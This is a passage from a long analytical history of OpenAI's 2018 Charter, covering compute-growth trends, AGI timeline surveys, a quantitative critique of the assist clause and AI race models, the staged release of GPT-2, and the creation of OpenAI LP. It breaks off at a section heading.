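In May 2018, Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez published *AI and Compute* on OpenAI's blog. *AI and Compute* examined how much computing power developers had used to train the largest AI systems since 2012, and how quickly that amount was growing. They counted the total arithmetic in each system's final training run, not the speed of the chips, and left out the failed experiments that came before it.

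Their unit was the petaflop/s-day, which means a thousand trillion operations per second for a whole day, or about 10^20 operations. Where a paper described a network in enough detail, they estimated the total like this:

operations = multiply-adds per example × 2 × 3 × number of examples × passes through the data

The 2 is there because each multiply-add is two operations. The 3 covers running the network and working out how to adjust it, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as running it. Where a paper gave too little detail, they multiplied the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and a guess at the fraction of that speed the researchers had used, typically a third for GPUs.

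Training AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Sutskever had helped create in 2012, took two GPUs five or six days, or roughly 0.006 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, took nearly 1,900, about 300,000 times as much. That is 18 doublings in a little over five years. Amodei and Hernandez put the doubling time at 3.5 months, or about elevenfold growth a year. Moore's law would have given a six- or sevenfold increase over the whole period.

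This is close to the tenfold annual growth Sutskever had predicted in July 2017, but he was predicting faster chips. Most of the growth that Amodei and Hernandez found came from developers spending more money to use more chips at once.

"AI and Compute," which OpenAI published in May 2018, did not predict a date for AGI. It argued that it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth in computing power used for the largest training runs would stop in the short term, and that the possibility of rapid progress was reason enough to work on safety and misuse immediately. The Charter similarly prepared for an early arrival of AGI without claiming that one was likely.

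The obvious objection was cost. In July 2018 Ryan Carey, writing for the research group AI Impacts, estimated that the price of the largest training runs was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate a single run would soon cost as much as the Apollo program, so he thought the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years. That December Ben Garfinkel went further, arguing that if the impressive results since 2012 had depended on a spending boom that could not last, the study was a reason to expect slower progress. His argument seems right, but it depends on how long investors would keep paying, which most people in 2018 underestimated.

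OpenAI later corrected the doubling time to 3.4 months, which makes little difference. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues made a bigger revision in 2022, using more data. Across over a hundred systems, they found a doubling time of about six months since 2010, or fourfold growth a year. In 2024 Epoch AI, the research group Sevilla runs, estimated growth of four to five times a year.

Over eight years, elevenfold annual growth multiplies computing power by about 200 million, while growth of 4.5 times a year multiplies it by about 170,000. The slowdown came quickly. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI described in May 2020, used at most about twice as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero, whereas the 2018 trend implied roughly 500 times as much. Anyone at OpenAI whose timeline assumed the trend would continue should have lengthened it, unless they also concluded that AGI would need less computing power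 than they had thought.

### How far OpenAI stood from other researchers

On June 26, the day after OpenAI announced its five-player Dota team, Brockman testified before two House science subcommittees. He attributed AI's fast progress to the growth in computing power. Many researchers agreed that progress was fast but did not think AGI was near.

The best evidence of what machine-learning researchers expected is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a survey that Katja Grace, John Salvatier, Allan Dafoe and colleagues carried out in 2016, released in 2017 and published in a journal in July 2018. They wrote to everyone who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people, about a fifth, replied. Grace and her colleagues asked when machines without human help would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers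 gave a 50 percent chance of this within 45 years, by about 2061, and a 10 percent chance within nine years, by 2025.

OpenAI's founders seemed to expect AGI decades sooner than the surveyed researchers partly because the definitions differed. The survey's "every task" is much harder to satisfy than the Charter's "most economically valuable work," so the same researchers would presumably have given earlier dates for AGI as OpenAI defined it. Brockman's wording narrows the gap further, since a researcher who gives AGI a 10 percent chance within nine years can honestly tell a donor that it "can really happen" within ten. Sutskever's July email is harder to reconcile with the survey, because he wrote as though his schedule was something to plan around.

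The survey is not a reliable guide either. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which ought to be about as hard as doing every task. The median answer was 122 years, compared with 45 for every task. A change in wording should not move a carefully considered date by 77 years. Respondents also expected that AI would not write a good high-school essay until about 2026, and it did so several years earlier. Sutskever had made roughly the opposite mistake about robots, expecting progress too soon.

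### The talks of the autumn

By the autumn OpenAI's leaders were publicly raising the possibility of early AGI. In September Brockman (2018) discussed what OpenAI's recent results implied for how people should plan for AGI, in *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI*. In November he gave a talk at Web Summit in Lisbon titled *Can We Rule Out Near-Term AGI?* The same month, Sutskever said at the AI Frontiers conference that OpenAI had reviewed six years of progress and concluded that near-term AGI should be taken as a serious possibility.

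A "serious possibility" is much weaker than a prediction. Brockman had told Musk in January that donors could be persuaded to believe in AGI within ten years, and by November he and Sutskever were making a vaguer version of that case to conference audiences. The public message moved closer to the private one over the year, but only the private estimate included a number of years.

Altman's plans for 2019 were much more ordinary. In his update to Musk on December 17 he listed a last Dota tournament, robot hands that could twirl pens, and language models that could write short stories. He also hoped that systems trained without labelled examples would eventually classify images without making mistakes a person wouldn't make, which he thought would suggest they had some understanding of concepts. He did not mention AGI. The update fits a timeline of ten years as well as one of thirty, but it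 is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI was two years away.

Musk was much gloomier. In a separate email to Sutskever and Brockman on December 26, he said that unless OpenAI changed dramatically, its chance of being relevant compared with DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." Even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, he said, because OpenAI needed billions every year, immediately. He also thought humanity's future was in the hands of someone whose name is redacted in the released email. His urgency suggests he still expected AGI fairly soon, since a laboratory with fifty years would have time to catch up.

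### The line about sharing

OpenAI also changed how it described itself to the US tax authorities. Willison (2026) explains in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that American nonprofits must state their mission in an annual tax return, and that the government can use the statement to judge whether they still deserve tax exemption. OpenAI ended its first statement, for 2016, by saying that it wanted to build AI as part of a larger community and "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way." It deleted that sentence from its return for 2018.

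*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) still includes the sentence under 2018 and 2019, but after the closing quotation mark. The sentence looks like it was struck through as a deletion and then lost that formatting, so the two accounts probably agree.

The deletion may not be connected with the publishing provision, although both suggest a move away from openness and both are dated 2018. Organizations file these returns after the year has ended, sometimes long after. OpenAI's return for 2024 came out in November 2025, according to Gioino. OpenAI may therefore have cut the sentence in 2019, when it had a new company and investors to think about. It gave no reason in the form, and Karpathy's worry about helping Google would explain the cut just as well as concern for safety would.

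The rest of the statement stayed the same. OpenAI still told the tax authorities that its goal was to advance "digital intelligence." Willison found that it first referred to general-purpose artificial intelligence in these returns in 2021, three years after defining AGI in the Charter.

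## What the wording does and does not assume about timing

The Charter's promises depend on assumptions about how AGI will arrive, such as whether anyone will see it coming. These are easy to mistake for a belief that AGI will arrive soon, but they don't require one, just as a fire drill assumes a few minutes' warning of a fire without assuming that a fire is likely this year.

### What each provision takes for granted

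Each of the main provisions makes sense only if certain things are true:

| Provision | What must be true | What this implies about the date |
|---|---|---|
| Race warning | Several developers get close to AGI at about the same time, and safety work slows them down | Nothing |
| Assist clause | OpenAI can see AGI coming about two years ahead, tell which project leads, judge that project's values and care, and help in the time left | About two years' notice, whenever AGI comes |
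| Publishing provision | Some research becomes dangerous to release before anyone builds AGI | Nothing |
| Technical leadership | Only a laboratory at the frontier has enough influence over AGI, and AI changes society before AGI arrives | A period of unstated length before AGI |
| "Substantial resources" | AGI costs a lot to build | Nothing |

The passage on technical leadership comes closest to expressing a belief about dates, but parts of it suggest a longer wait and parts a shorter one. OpenAI writes that AI will have "broad societal impact before AGI," which would be odd to stress if it expected AGI within a year or two. But it also writes that it must be at the cutting edge, which is expensive. A laboratory that expected AGI in 2070 could spend its money on safety research for a few decades and compete later, unless it thought latecomers could never catch up. The passage is therefore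 mild evidence that OpenAI thought AGI might come within its staff's careers, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI expected AGI in ten years or thirty.

The publishing provision depends much less on AGI arriving soon. A single result that criminals could use, such as a way to automate fraud, would be a reason to withhold research even if AGI were fifty years away.

The assist clause assumes the most about timing, because OpenAI would have to recognize about two years ahead that a rival was likely to succeed. Most of Sutskever's 2017 predictions proved too optimistic, and a rival's unpublished work would be even harder to judge.

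The clause also assumes that the race has a definite endpoint. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that much of the discussion of AI races makes the same assumption. They considered the case for it speculative. Companies might instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead of one another. The Charter's definition of AGI provides a nominal endpoint, but if AI overtakes people one occupation at a time, there may be no clear moment when a rival is two years from "success."

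Even with a clear definition of AGI, OpenAI would have to identify a single leading project and decide whether it was value-aligned and careful. It couldn't judge this from press releases, so the rival would have to show its plans and unreleased systems to a competitor when they were most valuable.

Two years would also have to be long enough for help to matter. In that time the two organizations would need to negotiate terms, satisfy competition law, move people and computers, and do the safety work. By Brockman's estimate, solving safety would take three years, so two years' notice would be enough only if the work was already well under way.

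### The two-year condition in numbers

Some simple arithmetic shows how far a short timeline can be from meeting the two-year condition. Suppose that in every year in which AGI has not yet arrived, the chance of it arriving is the same. Suppose also that someone's median estimate is *m* years away, meaning that they think AGI is as likely to come before then as after. The chance that AGI still hasn't arrived then halves every *m* years, and the chance that it arrives within the next two years is:

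1 − 2^(−2/*m*)

This gives a 9 percent chance of AGI within two years for a median of 15 years, 13 percent for 10 years, 29 percent for 4 years and 50 percent for 2 years. Someone in April 2018 who expected AGI in about ten years would therefore have given a 13 percent chance that anybody would build it by April 2020. The Charter's example concerns one particular project's chance of success, which would be lower still, so that person had no reason to trigger the clause in 2018.

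The same arithmetic makes Musk's February 2016 estimate look less extreme. If DeepMind's chances barely passed 10 percent in two to three years, and the yearly chance stayed constant, the median would be 13 to 20 years away. That is still a short timeline, because it gives DeepMind a 30 to 41 percent chance within ten years.

A constant yearly chance of AGI doesn't suit the view of someone like Sutskever, who thought that hardware had to improve for several years before AGI was possible. His view is closer to a bell curve. If the curve is centered on ten years with a standard deviation of three, AGI has about a two-thirds chance of arriving between years seven and thirteen, and less than a half-percent chance of arriving within the first two years.

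The bigger problem is that the clause might never give warning. If the yearly chance is constant and nobody learns anything new, a person with a ten-year median will put the chance of AGI within two years at 13 percent every year until it arrives, and the condition will never be met. With the bell curve, the two-year chance rises as the years pass without AGI, but it reaches 50 percent only around year ten, by which time AGI has already had an even chance of arriving. If the standard deviation is one year instead of three, the chance reaches 50 percent at about year eight. So OpenAI would get useful notice only if it could predict quite precisely when AGI would arrive, or if some new result made it obvious that a rival was close.

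The threshold would also produce false alarms. A project with a 51 percent chance of success within two years has a 49 percent chance of missing that deadline. If it did, OpenAI would have given up its own attempt for a project that was late or had failed, and the Charter does not specify whether OpenAI could start competing again. A higher threshold would reduce this risk but leave less time to help.

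The clause could stay inactive throughout a close race, the kind OpenAI said it was worried about. Suppose two rivals each have an independent 40 percent chance of building AGI within two years. The chance that both fail is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent. But the condition is not met, because neither rival's own chance is above one half. With three such rivals, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78 percent, and the condition is still not met.

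This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Laboratories use similar methods and often the same chips, so if one fails because the methods don't work, the others probably will too. If the two rivals were certain to succeed or fail together, the chance of AGI would be 40 percent, and the gap in the clause would disappear. The real chance is presumably between 40 and 64 percent. OpenAI could also deal with the problem by choosing a lower threshold, which the words "typical" and "might be" allow.

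A tie would be harder to deal with. If OpenAI and one rival each had a 60 percent chance of success, the rival would pass the threshold, but it wouldn't have come close to AGI "before we do." If both laboratories had made the same promise, each could reasonably wait for the other to step aside.

### How a race affects safety

The Charter's reasoning about races resembles earlier theoretical work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

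Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. It gets 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is the team's enmity, which ranges from 0 if it doesn't mind who wins to 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

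The answer is easiest to follow when every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of a good result. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). These two payoffs are equal when:

*s* = Δ/*e*

If the leader were any more careful than this, the runner-up would gain by taking fewer precautions and overtaking it. The leader therefore takes few precautions when its lead over a hostile rival is small, and can take more when its lead is large. When Δ is greater than *e*, the leader can be completely safe.

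Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that don't know even that. The second case sounds strange, but they thought it described AI research at the time, since groups knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be. Putting μ = 2 and *e* = 1 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
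|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

More surprisingly, teams that don't know where anyone stands are always the safest, because a team that can't tell whether it is just behind has less to gain from a small cut in safety. This is awkward for the assist clause, since OpenAI can only use it by finding out how close its rivals are. Keeping research secret might reduce the danger in some of these cases, but Armstrong and colleagues note that it can also make it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement. In the Charter,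 OpenAI said it expected to publish less, but it also promised to cooperate with a rival it would need to understand very well.

### Whether assisting a leader makes it safer

Teams in the model can't drop out or help one another, but the formula for the leader's safety gives some idea of what would happen if they could. Suppose *e* is 1, OpenAI is 0.2 behind the leader, and a third laboratory is 0.6 behind. The leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. If OpenAI stops competing, the nearest rival is 0.6 behind, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. If OpenAI's staff and computers also add 0.3 to the leader's capability, the chance falls to 10 percent.

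But if the third laboratory is only 0.25 behind the leader, OpenAI's withdrawal alone reduces the chance of disaster from 80 to 75 percent. Assisting the leader removes the incentive to cut safety only if nobody else is close behind. The promise therefore did more to reduce the risk in a race between OpenAI and DeepMind than it would in a race among half a dozen laboratories.

Another difficulty is that the promise covers only "value-aligned" rivals, so in a two-team race it applies where it is least necessary. OpenAI presumably wouldn't mind much if a rival with the same aims built AGI first, so *e* would be low. If *e* is 0.1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, the leader can already be completely safe without anyone stepping aside. If *e* is 1, the race is very dangerous, but OpenAI distrusts the leader, so the clause doesn't apply.

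This is a weakness in the clause, although the model probably exaggerates it. Laboratories with similar values can still compete hard for money, staff and credit. The model also assumes the same enmity between every pair of teams, so it omits the case where the clause would be most useful. If OpenAI trusted the leader and both feared the laboratory in third place, OpenAI's help could give the leader time to be careful.

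The argument for the assist clause includes no dates. The incentive to cut back on safety depends on how close the teams are to one another in the race. It is the same whether they finish in 2025 or 2075, so someone could accept the argument while thinking AGI was a lifetime away.

### Cooperating without giving up

A year after the Charter, Askell and colleagues were more optimistic about the problem. They treated safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to gain by being careless. They assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but admitted that this might be false, since companies that enter late can learn from the leader's mistakes.

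They identified five things that make cooperation more likely. It helps if companies trust one another to be careful, if they all gain a lot when everyone is careful, and if they all lose a lot when nobody is. It also helps if a careful company loses little when its rival cheats, and if the rival gains little by cheating.

Suppose two companies each get 3 if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 4. Let *p* be the chance that the other company is careful. Being careful is worth 3*p* on average, while being careless is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Being careless is therefore better, however much the companies trust each other. Now suppose that fines and lost customers reduce the 4 to a 2. Being careless is then worth *p* + 1, so trust matters, because being careful is better whenever *p* is above one half.

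Askell and colleagues thought that close competitors would make the problem worse, because each has more to gain by cheating. They quoted the assist clause as an example of what a company could do about this, but did not examine whether it would work. In their terms, the clause should reduce what a careful leader stands to lose, since a leader that slows down to test its system could expect OpenAI to help it rather than overtake it. This would change the leader's behaviour only if the leader believed that OpenAI would judge it fairly and keep its word.

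They also warned that when an agreement is unclear, companies may not be able to tell whether someone has broken it. The Charter has this problem. If OpenAI decided that a rival had a 45 percent chance of building AGI, or was not quite careful enough, nobody outside the company could show that OpenAI had broken its promise.

Askell and colleagues had a less drastic idea of cooperation than the Charter's. A company cooperates by maintaining an acceptable level of safety work, and can still compete as hard as ever on research. Nobody has to identify a leader or forecast AGI two years ahead, so this approach avoids most of the assist clause's assumptions. But Askell and colleagues expected that companies would find it difficult to agree on what is acceptable and check on one another, as the approach requires, because even developers struggle to measure how safe their systems are.

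The speed of progress also affects how likely companies are to cooperate. Companies that interact for many years can build trust and punish cheating. If AI improves very quickly near the end of development, they may get only one chance to cooperate, and Askell and colleagues thought this would weaken their incentive to do so. A promise made in advance is more valuable then. But this fast progress could still start late, so even this argument doesn't require AGI to be close.

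### A forecast, an insurance policy or a signal

Every provision of the Charter would still make sense if AGI were forty years away. The two years in the assist clause are a period of notice, which would be the same length in 2018 or 2058. The best evidence for reading the Charter as a forecast of early AGI is what its authors were saying in private, especially Brockman's loose ten-year estimate of January 2018. They may well have written about a late-stage race because they expected to be in one, but almost none of the evidence for that expectation is in the text.

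The wording fits an insurance policy better. People insure their houses against fires they don't expect, and OpenAI could reasonably prepare for an early AGI even if it thought the chance was only 10 percent. Like an insurance policy, the assist clause is conditional. The introductory note says the timeline to AGI is uncertain but promises that the Charter will guide OpenAI "throughout its development." In July 2026, *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, still recommended that AI laboratories have "merge-and-assist" clauses and "take them seriously."

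That recommendation also hints at the problem with the insurance reading. An insurance policy specifies what it covers and who decides on a claim, and the Charter does neither. If OpenAI had been relying on the clause, it might have named someone to track its rivals' progress or discussed terms with DeepMind in advance. The released emails from 2018 mention no such preparations. The clause may also fail if AGI arrives with little warning, so the insurance may not work on every timeline.

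The Charter could also have been a signal to the people OpenAI needed. The best evidence is Brockman's January 2018 "moral high ground" email, in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He wanted OpenAI to "be perceived as" a place that provides a public good to researchers and keeps other organizations honest. He expected its mission to become "a superpower as AGI grows near," so he seems to have thought that a good reputation would matter more if AGI was close.

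OpenAI's promise not to race would have appealed to some audiences but not others. A researcher worried about safety might be more willing to join the laboratory because of it, and a rival might be more willing to share information. An investor would see a risk that OpenAI would give up just before the work produced a return. That risk makes the promise more credible than one with no drawback for OpenAI. Still, on a ten-year timeline, the chance of having to keep the promise within two years was well under 13 percent, so the immediate drawback was small.

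The best evidence that the promise was not purely cosmetic is that at least one senior person at OpenAI took it seriously. According to the New Yorker investigation quoted in *OpenAI #16*, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands in 2019, with keeping the clause at the top. That account relies on Amodei's side of the story, and it shows what the clause meant to him, not to everyone who approved it. The text is still best described as insurance, though OpenAI may well have published it partly as a signal.

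## 2019 to early 2021: the first tests of the promises

OpenAI first used the Charter's publishing provision ten months after writing it. On February 14, 2019, it announced the language model GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), quoted the Charter's forecast that safety and security concerns would reduce OpenAI's publishing, and described the new work as "potentially representing the early beginnings of such concerns."

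### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in a text, using 40 gigabytes of writing from 8 million web pages found through links that Reddit users had rated well. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a neural network has learned), more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous language model. Without further training, it could also answer some questions, summarize and translate, though much less well than specialized systems.

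GPT-2 could sometimes continue an opening line in coherent English for a page or more. About half its attempts on familiar topics such as Brexit were reasonable. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts in bulk. It did not claim that the model was close to AGI, and these risks did not depend on AGI being near.

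OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, the training data and the training code. It published a research paper, a much smaller version of the model, and code for generating text with it. A spammer with a laptop could not rebuild GPT-2 from the paper, but a well-funded laboratory probably could, so OpenAI was probably not mainly trying to slow down Google. Karpathy had raised that competitive reason for secrecy a year earlier.

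OpenAI expected others to reproduce the work, and it didn't think anyone could control the underlying techniques without slowing AI research as a whole. It hoped to limit who could release such a model at first and to give the field time to discuss what researchers should publish. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right.

### The argument over the decision

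Many researchers thought OpenAI was wrong to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called the decision the end of OpenAI's "love affair with open source." *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objected that nobody could replicate the results without the code and detailed training information. But it also reported that two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modeling, had replicated GPT-2 in August.

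The Brown replication supports a different objection, that withholding a model does little to stop determined people. Two newcomers replicated the model in about six months, and a propaganda agency with a budget could presumably have done the same. OpenAI's caution may therefore have done the most harm to academics who wanted to study the model.

Critics also accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, a charge that DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Under Fire* repeated a year later. OpenAI's wording was fairly mild, but calling an invention too risky to release also implies that it is impressive, and the announcement ended by inviting people to apply for jobs.

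*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), which the teaching organization fast.ai published the day after the announcement, set out a case for release because that side had received less careful thought. It took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the model. It argued that judging possible misuse required people from several disciplines who knew the history of related fields.

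The Gradient also ran a defence, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. Critics had pointed out that Photoshop made fake images possible without ruining public life. The article argued in reply that fakes were now easier to make than ever, and that people relied more than ever on social media to find out what was true.

Much of the disagreement was about the purpose of the decision. The critics had a good case if the aim was to prevent harm from GPT-2, because the model was unreliable and others could copy it. But a fairly weak model was a sensible place to start if the aim was to practise withholding models before it mattered, since a mistake would do little harm. OpenAI relied on this second argument when it wrote that the field would eventually have to settle on rules for publication.

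### Nine months of staged release

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. It also began sharing the unreleased versions with outside researchers.

| Date in 2019 | Largest version released to the public | Versions still held back |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion |
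| May | 355 million | 774 million and 1.5 billion |
| August | 774 million | 1.5 billion |
| November | 1.5 billion | None |

(These are OpenAI's corrected sizes. It originally gave the two smallest as 117 million and 345 million.)

In deciding on the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could misuse the larger version and how soon others were likely to build something similar. It judged that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million version. By this reasoning, a laboratory can withhold a model only until its competitors catch up, since secrecy no longer protects anyone after that, but the Charter's publishing provision contains no such limit.

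By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI also described research by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell, who asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72 percent found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the result doesn't show that the model could fool people without that selection. OpenAI said such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it still released the 774-million-parameter version.

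Cornell's later results helped persuade OpenAI to release the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. People gave its text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million version. OpenAI reasoned that releasing the full model would add little risk, because its score was only 0.19 higher than the 774-million version's. The move to the 774-million version in August had raised the score by 0.65.

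OpenAI had also built a program that detected about 95 percent of GPT-2's writing. When few articles are machine-written, such a detector can still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 articles on a website are machine-written, and that the detector also wrongly flags 5 percent of human writing. It will catch 95 of the machine-written articles but also flag 495 written by people, so about five in six of the articles it flags will be human-written. With an accuracy of 99.9 percent on both kinds of article, about nine in ten of the flagged articles would be machine-written. In August OpenAI had said that a usable detector probably needed to be at least that accurate.

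OpenAI found "no strong evidence of misuse so far." Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had demonstrated that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism or anarchism, but this only showed that misuse was possible. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

There was little visible misuse of GPT-2, but it is hard to tell from this whether the caution was necessary. The model may have been harmless, the delay may have worked, or the people misusing it may have been discreet. The first explanation is the most likely, since several groups had their own copies by August and the full model has been free to download since November 2019 without any known disaster.

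The experiment had some influence on other laboratories. Hugging Face, which builds software for language models, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted similar staged releases. But the chip company Nvidia trained a model more than five times as large as GPT-2 while OpenAI was still holding back its own. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's technical report on the release, recommended better coordination between AI developers.

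OpenAI mentioned in a footnote that conversations with the groups that had replicated GPT-2 were difficult, because they involved speaking candidly about proprietary systems and OpenAI often did not know whom to contact at another organization. They concerned a model that still made basic errors, such as describing fires under water. The assist clause would require much harder conversations, in which a rival told OpenAI how close its own work was to AGI.

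### A "misplaced worry"

In April 2026, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI had been nervous about releasing GPT-2 because it was unsure of the effect on society. He called this "obviously in retrospect" a "misplaced worry," but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its strategy of releasing successive systems so that society can adapt to each. He called this strategy one of the most important things OpenAI had figured out.

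He is probably right about GPT-2 itself, but the broader concern seems to have been a year or two early rather than mistaken. In 2019 OpenAI warned that this kind of technology was making it cheaper to produce fake content, and that the public would have to become more skeptical of what it read online. When OpenAI's researchers tested the next model, GPT-3, in 2020, people could tell its short news articles from human ones only 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

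Altman's account also blurs a difference between the two strategies. Under staged release, OpenAI studied each version before deciding whether to publish a larger one, and it said publicly in August 2019 that bad results could change its plans. Iterative deployment is based on the view that society learns about AI by using it, so releasing a system is part of the safety plan. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risks, told Fortune (2025) that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before developers address them.

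In March 2025, Miles Brundage, who had helped write the GPT-2 announcement and later led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting the history of its approach to safety. OpenAI had attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an older view that AGI would arrive in one sudden jump. Brundage objected that the staged release had been gradual from the start and had not assumed such a jump. The 2019 documents support him, because in them OpenAI justified its caution by the risk of fake news and spam and said nothing about when or how AGI would arrive.

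### OpenAI LP

Less than four weeks after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI tested a different part of the Charter by bringing in investors. On March 11, 2019, Brockman and Sutskever announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit company controlled by the original nonprofit's board. They said OpenAI needed to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff in the coming years and had decided to grow much faster than it had planned at its founding.

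OpenAI called the new company "capped-profit." First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit. A year earlier, Altman had been considering a cap of 50 times the investment.

The Charter became part of the company's legal structure. OpenAI stated that the company's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the Charter's aims, so its managers had to put those aims ahead of investors' profits. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this obligation came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own part of the company, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

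The cover sheet of the partnership agreement, quoted in OpenAI's tax filing for 2020, advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that the partnership might never make a profit. It also stated that the Charter's principles took precedence over any obligation to make a profit.

Five days before the announcement, Altman sent Musk a draft of it, which is included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The passages on the Charter are nearly the same in both versions. The published version adds that OpenAI was committed to its mission "legally and personally," and leaves out an admission that OpenAI had not been able to raise enough money as a nonprofit.

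In both versions, OpenAI said it hoped to work out how to make money only after it had built safe AGI. In the draft, Altman had added in parentheses that it was open to "non-distracting revenue sources such as licensing in the interim." OpenAI also cut that phrase, but it was licensing its technology by the following year, as the deleted words had anticipated.

### From assisting to merging

The announcement restated the assist clause in a single sentence, which is identical in the draft and the published version. OpenAI introduced it with the words "As described in our Charter," but the sentence differs from the Charter in several ways:

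| | Charter, April 2018 | OpenAI LP announcement, March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the promise | OpenAI "commits" | OpenAI is "willing" |
| Other party | A value-aligned, safety-conscious project | A value-aligned organization |
| Condition | The project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does | A merger would avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritize |
| What OpenAI would do | Stop competing and start assisting | Merge |
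| Cost to investors | Not mentioned | Reduced or zero payouts |

The switch from assisting to merging matters most for who would be in charge. Under the Charter, OpenAI would give up the lead and assist a rival, which would remain in control. The 2019 sentence would allow a merger instead, in which the two sides would bargain over control and OpenAI could end up running the combined organization, keeping the lead by absorbing a competitor.

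The newer wording goes further than the Charter in letting OpenAI merge as soon as competition starts to make safety work difficult. OpenAI would not have to wait until a rival was likely to build AGI within two years, or predict AGI that far ahead. The newer wording also covers a tie in which neither laboratory is clearly ahead, a case the Charter does not address.

OpenAI probably did not intend to replace the clause. The sentence is a short summary in an announcement about corporate structure, and it seems meant mainly to warn investors that OpenAI might hand over their profits to keep its promise. The full Charter stayed in force, and the new company's main duty was to the Charter. Someone who had signed those agreements would have found it difficult to sue OpenAI for stepping aside.

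The legal change therefore made the promise safer to keep but gave no one outside OpenAI a way to enforce it. The board still decided what the Charter required, including whether a rival was value-aligned and how likely it was to succeed.

The new structure is only weak evidence about when OpenAI expected AGI. Investors who will be paid after AGI arrives have a strong financial reason to want it soon, and few venture capital funds can wait forty years. But OpenAI had told these investors to think of their money as a donation, and the first round included Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, which could wait longer.

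In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and, as Fortune described the following year, became the preferred partner for commercializing any technology that OpenAI chose to license on the way to AGI. OpenAI announced that the two companies would build a computing platform "which will scale to AGI." It gave no date, but "will" was much more confident than the Charter, which called the timeline uncertain. The New Yorker later reported that Amodei demanded in 2019 that Altman keep the assist clause, which suggests that some OpenAI staff were not sure it would survive.

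### The staff vote

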